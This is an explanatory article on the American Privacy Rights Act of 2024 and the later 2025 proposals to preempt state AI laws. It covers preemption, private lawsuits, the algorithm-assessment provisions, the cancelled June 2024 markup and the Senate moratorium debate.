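# The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 and the later proposals to combine privacy law with AI preemption

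## The bargain in the April 2024 draft

The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) was a proposed United States law on what companies may do with personal data. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both from Washington State, released it as a discussion draft on 7 April 2024. McMorris Rodgers chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Cantwell the Senate Commerce Committee, the two committees that handle privacy bills. The country had no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes covered only particular kinds of data, such as health, financial and children's data, and a growing number of states had passed general privacy laws. APRA would have replaced most of those state laws with a single national one and, in return, let individuals sue companies that broke it.

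### Preemption and the right to sue

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal law can be a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter rules as well. Most federal privacy statutes so far are floors, and the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (2025) found that they generally leave states free to add their own standards. HIPAA, the health privacy law, for example, sets minimum standards for health care organizations nationwide, and HIPAA Journal notes that Texas has gone further with its own statute.

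Business groups wanted a federal privacy law that states could not exceed, because a company with customers in every state has to follow every state's law. *Privacy Bill Faceoff* (2024), a comparison by the technology policy think tank ITIF, counts 15 comprehensive state laws by April 2024. ITIF had estimated in 2022 that fifty such laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. That is a worst case, since 35 states had not passed one, but even a small fraction of that cost would explain why companies might accept a fairly demanding federal law if it replaced the state laws.

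A private right of action lets individuals sue over a violation instead of leaving enforcement to public officials. State privacy laws rarely grant one. California's does, but only for data breaches, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide to the draft, *American Privacy Rights Act*. Many Democrats thought that privacy rights meant little if people could not enforce them. Cantwell said a federal law must "give consumers the ability to enforce that right" in the sponsors' joint announcement, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee as *Committee Chairs Rodgers, Cantwell Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*. Republicans had long worried about what the lawsuits would cost, according to the lobbying firm Thorn Run's memo, *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024).

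Two proposals from the previous Congress show how far apart the parties were. Cantwell's own bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, would have let individuals sue and displaced only less protective state laws. A House Republican draft of November 2021, the Control Our Data Act, would have displaced state laws without giving individuals a right to sue. Any deal would have to combine the right to sue from Cantwell's bill with the broader preemption from the Republican draft. Both proposals appear in a comparison in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

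### The 2022 attempt

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was an attempt at that deal. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who then chaired the House committee, worked on it with McMorris Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. It would have preempted state privacy laws and let individuals sue, a combination that set it apart from earlier bills. The committee approved it 53–2 on 20 July 2022.

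The two no votes came from California Representatives Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Every California member at the markup backed an Eshoo amendment to let states pass stronger laws. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, wrote to House leaders to oppose the bill and ask for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Thorn Run reported that Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, then refused to hold a floor vote because she feared for California's law.

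Cantwell objected instead that ADPPA had "major enforcement holes." Individuals would have had to wait two years before they could sue, and they would first have had to notify their state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The bill also left most arbitration clauses in force, voiding them only for people under 18. These clauses, common in the small print of online services, send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The gap was a sore point for Cantwell, according to *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act*, an analysis from IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff.

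In August 2022, forty-eight public interest groups urged Pelosi to move ADPPA forward, warning that failure might "forestall progress on this issue for years to come." The bill went no further. California objected that it preempted too much state law, and Cantwell thought its enforcement was too weak. The April 2024 draft did a great deal to address Cantwell's objection but little to address California's.

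### What the states would have lost

APRA opened with a statement of purpose, to "establish a uniform national privacy and data security standard" (quoted in Route Fifty's *National data privacy standard would preempt state efforts*, 2024). Thorn Run took this as a response to people who thought ADPPA had preempted too little.

No state could "adopt, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect" a law or other requirement "covered by the provisions" of the Act or of regulations under it, according to the main analysis of the draft, the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). The phrase "covered by the provisions" limits the clause to state law on matters that the Act itself regulates, rather than all state law about technology or data. A state-law right to have personal data deleted would be preempted, because APRA had a deletion right, but a state rule on something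 APRA did not regulate would remain in force.

How much state law APRA would preempt depends on how a court reads "covered by." A court could read it narrowly, so that APRA preempts a state rule only if it imposes much the same duty, or broadly, so that it preempts every state rule on the same subject. In a June 2024 letter published by EFF (2024), the digital-rights group, a coalition gave Colorado as an example. The state had just passed a law requiring impact assessments of AI systems that make certain "consequential decisions." The April draft of APRA also required impact assessments of algorithms, so a court might well have found Colorado's law "covered by" it. The coalition raised the same worry about state codes for the design of children's online services. Under this wording, each duty on algorithms that Congress wrote into the Act could also preempt a set of state AI rules.

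After the operative words comes the preserved-law list, the categories of state law that the clause leaves in force. It was long. It included:

- consumer protection laws of general applicability, along with contract and tort law
- civil rights laws
- laws on the privacy of employees and of students
- laws on health information, medical records and HIV status
- laws on data breach notification and on non-consensual pornography

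Some of these categories are broad enough to undo part of the preemption rule. Mayer Brown's *Chairs of House and Senate Commerce Committees Announce Consumer Privacy Legislation* (2024), a law firm's alert, warned companies that plaintiffs might still bring privacy claims under other state statutes. Colorado could have argued that a law against unfair AI decisions is a civil rights law and therefore falls within one of the categories. In the first version of its analysis, dated 7 May, the Congressional Research Service expected lawsuits over the limits of the categories. It also questioned how preemption would apply to small businesses, which APRA exempted if they had no more than $40 million in revenue, held data on no more than 200,000 people and did not sell it. If the Act displaced state privacy laws even for these businesses, neither APRA nor state privacy law would bind them.

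State attorneys general and privacy agencies would have kept a role, because they could have enforced APRA itself in federal court. IAPP suspected that the drafters had chosen this wording with the California agency in mind.

### What individuals would have gained

Section 19 of the draft created the private right of action, which covered only parts of the Act. Individuals could sue a company that transferred their sensitive data, or collected or used their biometric or genetic information, without their consent. They could also sue if a company refused to let them see, correct, delete or export their data, or if its security failures led to a breach. A plaintiff who won could get actual damages, an injunction, and legal fees and costs. Actual damages cover losses the plaintiff can prove, which in privacy cases are often small or hard to show. The draft set no general fixed sum per violation.

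The draft required most individuals to give a company 30 days' written notice before suing, naming the provisions it had violated. If the individual sought an injunction, the company could use that time to fix, or "cure", the violation. It had no right to cure when the individual sought damages. Claims of "substantial privacy harm" were exempt from both the notice requirement and the right to cure.

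The draft defined that term as either of two things, Mayer Brown explained. One is an alleged financial harm of at least $10,000. The other is an alleged physical or mental harm that involves at least one of the following:

- treatment by a bona fide health care provider, such as a hospital or clinic
- physical injury
- a highly offensive intrusion into what a reasonable person would expect to keep private
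- discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability

The same definition helped determine who could avoid arbitration. A person under 18, or anyone alleging substantial privacy harm, could go to court despite having agreed to arbitrate, and a federal court would settle any dispute over whether the exception applied. Everyone else remained bound by their arbitration agreements. A customer who lost $500 because a company failed to secure her account would have to give notice, and the company could hold her to any arbitration clause she had accepted when she signed up. If she lost $10,000, neither obstacle would apply. Ordinary consumer losses are probably closer to the first case, so the right to sue was narrower than it sounds, though still broader than what most states offered. In Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Privacy Bill Poses Enforcement Questions for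 Litigators*, Austin Mooney, a partner at the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, called it "stronger than anything we're seeing on the state level right now", with a possible exception for California's data breach suits.

Residents of two states could have recovered more under the draft. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and Genetic Information Privacy Act let people collect fixed sums without proving a loss. For violations that happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, APRA would have let courts award the same sums, up to $5,000 per violation under the biometric law and up to $15,000 under the genetic one. Californians suing over a data breach could have claimed the amount set by California law, up to $750 per incident or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

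ADPPA had expressly preserved both Illinois statutes and California's right to sue over breaches. APRA displaced them and kept only their remedies, under its own definitions and exceptions. Mayer Brown thought this change could cause Illinois plaintiffs to lose some cases. APRA counted data as biometric only if a company could reasonably link it to a particular person, and it let companies collect such data without consent to protect security or maintain their systems, an exception that Illinois's biometric law lacks.

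Plaintiffs could have sued sooner under APRA than under ADPPA. APRA would have allowed suits as soon as it took effect, 180 days after enactment. ITIF and Thorn Run put ADPPA's delay at four years, but the Congressional Research Service, working from the version the committee approved, puts it at two.

### The rules on discrimination and algorithms

Sections 13 and 14 of the draft went beyond ordinary privacy law. Neither was in the bill that McMorris Rodgers introduced in June 2024.

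According to IAPP, Section 13 began by barring companies from handling personal data in a way that discriminated against people, or kept them from using goods and services on equal terms, because of their race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The ban applied whether or not an algorithm was involved.

The rest of the section dealt with "covered algorithms." The official text on the Senate Commerce Committee website defines a covered algorithm as a computational process, including one that uses machine learning or other AI techniques, that uses personal data to make a decision or help a human make one. The definition includes ranking and recommending content, so it covers the algorithms behind social media feeds as well as those behind credit scores.

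"Large data holders" had to assess the impact of such algorithms. These were companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handled the data of more than five million people, or the sensitive data of more than 200,000, with further thresholds for devices. The duty arose when a company used an algorithm in a way that posed a "consequential risk" of harm in any of five areas:

- people under 17
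- housing, education, employment, health care, insurance or credit
- access to places open to the public
- disparate impact by race or another protected trait, meaning that an outcome falls more heavily on one group
- disparate impact by political party registration

ADPPA also required assessments, but critics considered its version too broad, and Thorn Run attributed the new list to that criticism. According to Dori's *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024*, each assessment had to describe how the company designed the algorithm, what data went in and what came out, whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and what the company was doing to reduce harm. The company had to send the assessment to the FTC every year and make it public.

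The draft set a lighter duty for companies of other sizes. Starting two years after enactment, any covered company that "knowingly develops" a covered algorithm would have had to evaluate the algorithm's design and inputs, including the training data, before deploying it. The FTC could have written rules to exempt low-risk algorithms.

Section 14, which had no counterpart in ADPPA, let individuals opt out when anyone used a covered algorithm "to make or facilitate a consequential decision" about them. The sponsors described this as a decision on housing, employment, health care, credit, education, insurance or access to public places. The duty applied to every "entity," which the draft defined to include any company, partnership or association, so even a small business exempt from the rest of the Act might have had to offer the choice. Brody, managing attorney at the Lawyers' Committee for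 Civil Rights Under Law, told the House committee that this right and the limits on arbitration were key improvements on earlier bills. Pallone had similarly argued in October 2023 that the "bedrock of any AI regulation must be privacy legislation," a remark quoted in IAPP's *How APRA could affect AI*.

### First reactions

Microsoft, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the *Washington Post* editorial board welcomed the draft in its first two weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, every witness at a House hearing on 17 April agreed that it was the "best chance" for "getting something done."

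The day before that hearing, the California Privacy Protection Agency opposed the draft's treatment of state law in *American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024), a letter to McMorris Rodgers and the subcommittee chair, Gus Bilirakis. In its public announcement (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024), the agency warned that the state's main privacy statute and its Delete Act could both be in jeopardy, perhaps irreversibly. It wanted Congress to set minimum protections that states could exceed, which APRA would not have allowed.

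The sponsors had promised a national standard "stronger than any state," but one of the agency's examples casts doubt on that promise. California was drafting rules that would let people refuse to have their personal information used to train automated decision-making tools. APRA's opt-out applied to decisions an algorithm makes about a person, not to the use of that person's data to train it. The California rules were only a draft, but a federal ceiling on state privacy law might have prevented the state from ever finishing them.

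The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, thought the preemption clause was too narrow. It also opposed the private right of action, the algorithm provisions and the right to opt out of targeted advertising. ITIF also thought the preemption clause was too narrow, and asked why Illinois and California should get special remedies when many other states had passed privacy laws too. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, wrote that he "cannot support any data privacy bill that empowers trial lawyers" (quoted in Saniuk-Heinig, *Private Rights of Action in US Privacy Legislation*).

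Editing the preserved-law list could not satisfy both camps, because the Chamber wanted to remove the same categories that would be added for California. In their 7 April announcement, the sponsors had already said the draft "strikes a meaningful balance" on the issues holding up privacy legislation, which Troutman Pepper's *Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation Unveiled in Congress* (2024) identified as preemption and private suits. Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and Wicker had used nearly the same words for ADPPA in 2022, but this time Cantwell was one of the sponsors.

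## The rewritten bill and the cancelled markup, May to June 2024

McMorris Rodgers's committee revised APRA twice before introducing it as H.R. 8818 on 25 June 2024. The revisions added rules on children's privacy and cut the rules on discrimination and algorithms, but kept the original compromise of preemption and the right to sue. A subcommittee approved the bill in May. The full committee never voted on it, because House Republican leaders opposed it and the committee cancelled the markup minutes before the start.

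### The May draft

The second draft dates from 21 May, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory, Litigation Update* (2024), and the House subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce took it up two days later. Its main addition was a second title, COPPA 2.0, which would have amended the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Pallone had complained that the April draft did too little for children, and he wanted more than the new title offered. Axios' *Privacy bill facing hurdles in House* (2024) noted that nothing in the title stopped social media platforms from escaping liability by claiming not to know a user's age.

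This draft kept the algorithm rules. Companies would still have assessed the impact of their algorithms, but reported the results to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, instead of the FTC. Axios thought some companies might welcome the switch because they considered the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, too tough on technology firms. They were less happy about a provision for outside auditors, because such audits had no established standards.

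### What the committee cut in June

The third draft appeared just after 5 p.m. on 20 June. The next day, IAPP's Washington director, Zweifel-Keegan, reported in *A view from DC* that it no longer contained the section on civil rights and algorithms or the opt-out from consequential decisions. The two sections had filled 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*. They would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required assessments of algorithms.

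Neither McMorris Rodgers's office nor Pallone's answered The Record's request for comment. Axios suggested the cut might have been meant to satisfy House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who wanted nothing in the bill that could count as AI regulation. Joe Jones, IAPP's research director, told The Record that "horse trading" was the likely cause. He also noted that Pallone, who had not clearly backed the earlier drafts, seemed to support this one.

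Both accounts could be right. Pallone had called privacy law the bedrock of AI regulation, so he had little reason to want the algorithm rules removed. But he had asked for stronger protections for children, and the June draft partly provided them. Under that draft, a company would count as knowing that a user was a child or teenager if the circumstances "fairly implied" it. The committee may have dropped the algorithm rules to win Republican support and strengthened the children's rules to win Pallone's, though this is an inference from what each side wanted.

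The software industry group SIIA (2024) welcomed the deletions. Civil-rights advocates objected to them and to a new exemption for data that stays on a person's device. Brody, who had praised the opt-out in April, called the exemption a "massive loophole" that would grow as devices did more of their own processing. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told TechTarget (2024) that a company could, for example, put an algorithm on someone's phone and use the data already there to make decisions.

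Some changes tightened the rules for companies. The rewritten bill would have required them to get express consent to collect biometric or genetic data, and it dropped the exceptions that had made the April draft different from Illinois law.

### What H.R. 8818 kept

McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill with Pallone, Bilirakis and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. As introduced, the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) has the same list of sections as the 20 June draft.

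Section 117 let individuals sue, a right that Axios judged had become only "a tiny bit narrower." Before claiming damages, they had to give a company 60 days' notice, up from 30 in earlier drafts, and the company could use that time to settle. This applied even to people who had suffered a substantial privacy harm, unless they also sought a preliminary injunction or a temporary restraining order. The bill kept the special awards for people in Illinois and California.

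Section 118 would preempt state law "covered by the provisions" of the bill's first title, the same test as in April, but it listed 16 categories of state law that would be preserved. Under a new paragraph, the title would preempt state protections for children and teenagers only where they conflicted with it, and states could enact stronger ones. This largely addressed the concern about state design codes for children's services. For everyone else, the bill still largely prevented states from enacting stronger privacy protections.

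Another clause in Section 118, which preserved "any State statute creating a remedy for civil relief," shows why business groups called the preemption weak. Read literally, it might have saved Illinois's biometric law, which lets individuals sue. But Section 117 seems to have been written on the assumption that APRA would displace that law, so a court would have had to reconcile the two sections.

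By then APRA combined general privacy provisions with children's privacy provisions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Announces Full Committee Markup of 11 Bills* (2024) listed it for markup on 27 June with the Kids Online Safety Act and nine other bills, on subjects from telehealth to AM radio. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required large platforms to take "reasonable care" that features such as autoplay and personalized recommendations did not harm minors, according to MediaPost's *House Committee Cancels Privacy Bill Markup*. It had more than 60 cosponsors in the Senate.

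Attaching popular children's measures to APRA might have helped the disputed privacy bill pass, but it could also have delayed those measures. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had worked on the children's provisions with Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican. On the eve of the markup, she said the children's bills should pass separately because the politics of deleting the civil-rights provisions could complicate COPPA 2.0 if it stayed attached to APRA. Walberg thought COPPA 2.0 could pass both chambers by itself. Both spoke to Communications Daily for *House Speaker Silent on Privacy Bill's Potential Opposition* (2024). The markup was cancelled the next day, which stopped all 11 bills.

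### California's opt-out before and after the deletion

Removing the algorithm rules also changed which state laws APRA would preempt. California's draft rules on automated decision-making, a good test of this change, would have let people opt out when a company used automated technology to make decisions about them in areas including financial services, housing, education and employment. The rules would also have required companies to disclose that they used the technology and to give people access to the personal information involved.

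The May draft would probably have preempted the state opt-out. It included its own opt-out from algorithmic decisions, which covered much the same areas. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the drafters had designed this opt-out to match those some states already offered. A state rule that close to a federal one is "covered by" it even on a narrow reading of the phrase. California could have argued that its rule was a civil rights law and therefore belonged on the list of preserved laws. The coalition letter of 17 June, EFF's *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA's Approach to Preemption* (2024), expressed doubt that this would work, because the right came from a general privacy statute and courts might not see it as a "traditional" civil right. The rule's protections for employees were more likely to survive, since the list preserved state laws on employee privacy.

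H.R. 8818 had no opt-out from algorithmic decisions, so California's opt-out would have survived under a narrow reading of "covered by." Axios read the June draft narrowly, reporting that it reserved preemption for state laws that "look like APRA." Under a broad reading, a court might have decided that Congress had dealt with the whole subject and preempted California's rule, because the bill limited how companies could process personal data in general and Section 106 created other opt-out rights. California's disclosure and access duties were more likely to be preempted than its opt-out, because Sections 104 and 105 covered transparency and individuals' control over their data.

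California would most likely have kept the opt-out and lost some of the duties around it, though this is an inference from the wording, which no court ever interpreted. The California Privacy Protection Agency's letter of 26 June, *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), did not settle the matter. In it, the agency argued that the bill would preempt "nearly every provision" of the state's main privacy law. The agency had complained in April about the effect on automated decision-making rules, but it did not mention them in June, perhaps because the deletion had reduced the threat or because it had other priorities.

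If this reading is right, the deletion hurt people in states with no such rule, who lost the prospect of a federal opt-out, and helped states that wanted to write their own rules.

### 25 to 27 June

On Tuesday 25 June, the day McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill, 56 civil-society groups asked her and Pallone to postpone the markup and restore the civil-rights and algorithm section. They wrote in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) that the bill should not advance without that section, and complained that the committee had consulted nobody before cutting it. The signatories included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had welcomed the April draft, and the National Consumer Law Center (2024), which called the new version "worse than no bill."

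Two advertising associations warned that the new draft would "eviscerate" their industry because it restricted using people's activity across unrelated sites to target ads. A coalition of business and technology associations had already written to McMorris Rodgers demanding that the bill fully preempt state privacy laws. Among conservatives, the advocacy group CatholicVote objected to the bill's coverage of nonprofits, while the Heritage Foundation's technology center praised the new draft, according to Duball's *Stakeholders consider impacts of latest APRA draft text*.

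House Speaker Mike Johnson met McMorris Rodgers and four other Republicans from the committee that Tuesday. Lobbyists told Communications Daily that he recommended pulling the bill. McMorris Rodgers went ahead, and on Wednesday afternoon she gathered the committee's Republicans to discuss it. One member told Axios that the meeting was emotional and aggressive (*Inside the drama and disagreements ahead of APRA's markup*, 2024). Asked whether she had the votes, McMorris Rodgers said "we're working it." Buddy Carter of Georgia was undecided, and some members worried that the wording on health data would expose medical technology companies to lawsuits for sharing information with doctors. Jay Obernolte of California thought the bill could be better but planned to vote for it.

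That evening Johnson and Scalise spoke to the committee's Republicans without McMorris Rodgers. IAPP, citing a Punchbowl News report, wrote that Scalise explained his objections and said he had tried to intervene in the drafting but she had not let him.

Members and observers were filing into the committee room on Thursday morning when a Republican staff member announced, five minutes before the scheduled start, that the markup was off. Eshoo, who had voted against ADPPA in 2022, and Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, found out at the same time as the public. The notice posted by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *CANCELLED* (2024), did not include a reason. McMorris Rodgers's spokesperson declined to tell The Hill why the committee had also dropped the other ten bills (*Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*).

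McMorris Rodgers told reporters, "This is not how the House is supposed to operate," according to Axios' *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). She blamed confusion and misrepresentation about the bill and said she wanted to reschedule the markup as soon as possible. Pallone called it "outrageous" that Republican leaders would interfere with the committee's work, and promised to keep working with her. Johnson wrote that he was committed to building consensus in the House on a data privacy bill.

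### Why the markup failed

The immediate cause of the cancellation was the leadership's opposition. McMorris Rodgers said she believed at the start of the week that she had the votes to get the bill out of committee, but that by Thursday morning the leaders did not support it in its current form. Walberg, speaking to Communications Daily for *House Commerce Cancels Privacy Markup Amid GOP Tension* (2024), rejected the word "interference" but agreed that the leaders had made clear they would not bring this version to the floor.

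McMorris Rodgers could have lost her majority in committee for that reason alone. Carter and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky both wanted a commitment to a floor vote before the committee advanced the bill. Without one, members would have had to take a public position, months before an election, on a contested bill that had little chance of becoming law. Her support may have been weak anyway. According to Raw Story, two Republicans told Politico that the leaders had warned her of opposition from several committee members.

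The leaders themselves seem to have objected mainly to private suits. In mid-May, aides to Johnson, Scalise and Majority Whip Tom Emmer told trade associations that none of the three could support the bill while it combined a private right of action with weak preemption. On 6 June, leadership aides asked about 30 industry representatives whether they would back APRA if they got every other change they wanted but the right to sue remained. The groups present said no, people familiar with the meeting told Axios for *House GOP leadership still wary of privacy bill* (2024). On the eve of the markup, Scalise pointed to the right to sue, and Walberg called it the "biggest concern." The law firm Akin also blamed the right to sue for the cancellation, in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024).

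A Republican committee staffer disagreed and told reporters that misinformation was a bigger problem for that week's markup than private lawsuits. Some critics may well have misdescribed the bill, but the staffer worked for the committee that had written it and had a reason to treat objections as misunderstandings. The leaders had also been bringing up the right to sue for more than a month.

Preemption also mattered, though how much is less clear. After the cancellation, a House Republican aide and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) both listed it with private suits as an unresolved issue. The answer at the 6 June meeting suggests that stronger preemption would not have won over business groups while the right to sue remained, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted the existing preemption clause without that right. Some California Democrats objected that the bill preempted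 too much. Zoe Lofgren, who was not on the committee, wanted federal law to set a minimum standard for privacy that states could exceed, and lobbyists expected her state's delegation to make the bill harder to pass.

The loss of civil-rights support is the weakest explanation for the cancellation itself. TechTarget attributed the decision to criticism from civil liberties groups, and the Leadership Conference took credit in *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024). The timing fits, since the groups asked for a postponement on Tuesday and got one on Thursday. But the Leadership Conference thanked Pallone for helping to pull the bill, and he was publicly furious that the markup had not gone ahead. Schakowsky disliked the deletion of the civil-rights section but still planned to vote yes, saying Congress could fix the problem later. The Republican leaders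 had already opposed the bill in May, before the section was removed.

The deletion could have hurt the bill more on the House floor, where it would have needed many Democratic votes because Republicans were divided. Opposition from 56 groups would have made those votes harder to get. If the committee cut the algorithm rules to win over Scalise, it lost allies and still did not get his support.

McMorris Rodgers was about to retire from Congress, and the committee never held the postponed vote. The official record at govinfo (2024) lists no action on H.R. 8818 after its referral to committee on 25 June. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

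## The 2025 proposals on privacy and state AI laws

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky succeeded McMorris Rodgers as chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the start of 2025 and restarted its privacy work from scratch. In February the committee asked how a federal privacy law should treat state AI rules. In May, before it had produced a privacy bill, it approved a ten-year ban on enforcing those rules. The Senate removed the ban in July, Republican leaders failed to attach a successor to the annual defense bill, and in December President Trump issued an executive order instead. No bill text published that year combined AI preemption with a general privacy law.

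### The privacy working group

Guthrie and the committee's vice chairman, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, announced a privacy working group on 12 February. All nine members were Republicans, and Axios (2025) took the group as a sign that House Republicans were starting over. Zweifel-Keegan thought they wanted to agree among themselves before pursuing major legislation, whereas McMorris Rodgers had first made a deal with Cantwell on APRA. But a one-party group would make Democratic votes harder to win later. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP he was disappointed by the partisan membership and the absence of Bilirakis, who had helped introduce H.R. 8818.

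Jay Obernolte of California, one of the nine, had planned to vote for APRA in June 2024. He had also chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which published its recommendations at the end of that year. In the week of the announcement, he told a technology policy conference that Congress should set national AI rules before the states created a patchwork, as they had in privacy.

On 21 February the group published a list of questions, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025), with answers due by 7 April. The only question on AI was how a federal privacy law should "account for state-level AI frameworks, including requirements related to automated decision-making." It left open whether Congress should replace the state rules with federal ones, add them to a list of preserved laws, or displace them without replacing them. The group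 also asked about the "appropriate degree of preemption" of state privacy law.

The request asked for the benefits and costs of "expert agencies retaining sole authority to enforce" the law, without using the phrase "private right of action." If agencies have sole authority, individuals cannot sue, so Privacy Daily's *House Republicans Seek Input on Private Right of Action, AI Preemption* (2025) listed the elimination of private suits among the topics. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert, *House Committee Seeks Comment on New Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025), noted that the request never mentioned private suits, but it presumed the committee would consider comments on them. Privacy Daily's reading fits the wording better, although an earlier question, on "how consumers enforce these protections", gave supporters of private suits a place to argue for them.

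### Why state privacy laws and AI rules overlap

The request said that most general state privacy laws already regulate AI through their rules on automated decision-making. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) lists 17 states, including California and Texas, whose privacy laws let people opt out of profiling. Profiling usually means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's finances, health, interests or movements. A retailer that uses software to predict a customer's health from her purchases is profiling her, even if no one calls the software AI. These states also require companies to assess the risks of some of this processing.

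Steve Elkins, the state representative who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the law's profiling provisions. Companies profile people with methods that range from ordinary regression to neural networks, and he doubted that any judge or jury could determine where on that range AI begins.

A federal law on privacy or AI can displace state law on the other subject. For example, the April 2024 draft of APRA, a privacy bill, could have displaced Colorado's AI law, and the AI moratorium proposed in 2025 could have displaced parts of state privacy laws.

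### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium first appeared in the House committee's part of the budget bill, later called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that Guthrie told Privacy Daily the language came from Obernolte and members of the AI task force. Obernolte was thus involved in both the privacy group and the moratorium, but the clause itself did not mention a federal privacy law or depend on one.

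The proposed moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws. The House-passed text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), defined an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. The process had to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that would "materially influence or replace human decision making."

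That definition resembles APRA's definition of "covered algorithm", except that APRA's applied only to processes using personal data. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing requirements for impact assessments and opt-outs like those in APRA's April draft.

The clause had exceptions for laws that make AI easier to deploy, laws that treat AI the same as other systems doing comparable work, and provisions that carry criminal penalties. But the House text joined the first two exceptions with "and", so read literally, it would have exempted a general law only if that law's main purpose was also to help AI adoption. Hardly any consumer protection law would meet that test. A court might well have looked for a more sensible reading, but states would have had to argue for it.

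Cantwell's summary gives examples of what the moratorium would have blocked:

- Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, then due to take effect in February 2026
- California's requirement that developers of generative AI disclose information about their training data
- state and city bans on software that sets rents
- state rules on how agencies buy and use commercial AI
- laws that let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes

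The summary predicted that only the provisions of state privacy laws that apply to AI systems would be preempted, including the profiling opt-outs. Elkins agreed that Minnesota's opt-out would probably be preempted. Collin Walke, a lawyer who had led work on a privacy law in the Oklahoma legislature, expected existing privacy laws to escape preemption, because preempting so many states' laws would mean a big legal fight and most companies could already comply. He may be right about whether anyone would bother to fight, but the definition of an automated decision system supports Elkins and Cantwell on what the clause covered.

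By this measure the moratorium went further than H.R. 8818, which would probably have left California's planned opt-out from automated decisions in place. The moratorium would have made that opt-out unenforceable without creating a federal right to replace it. The section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly with AI, but it would have put no duties on AI companies and given individuals no new rights.

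Pallone moved to delete the moratorium at the markup that began on 13 May, calling it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech." He said Republicans had refused to move a bipartisan privacy bill in 2024 and now wanted to leave the states powerless as well. His amendment failed 24–29. Guthrie conceded at the markup that Congress still had to write a national standard for AI. IAPP reported that the House passed the budget bill 215–214 on 22 May, after the drafters had added the exception for criminal penalties.

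### The Senate's version and the 99–1 vote

Republicans were using the reconciliation process, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions in such a bill that are not mainly about the budget. Cruz, who now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, so that states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted this.

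Cruz's text referred to a new $500 million fund, but Cantwell argued that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk. Opposition to the moratorium was bipartisan and included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, was among the opponents. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, publicity rights, and unfair or deceptive practices, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*.

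A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that a law aimed at AI voice copies falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate almost by definition. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably not survive, and that state data protection laws might lose their exemption too. They also expected the moratorium to let companies sue states that tried to enforce a blocked law, whereas APRA would have let individuals sue companies.

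A letter from 130 organizations made a similar objection to the burden test, and IAPP credited it with changing Blackburn's mind. Cruz would not remove the wording, so Blackburn withdrew from the deal. She then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium.

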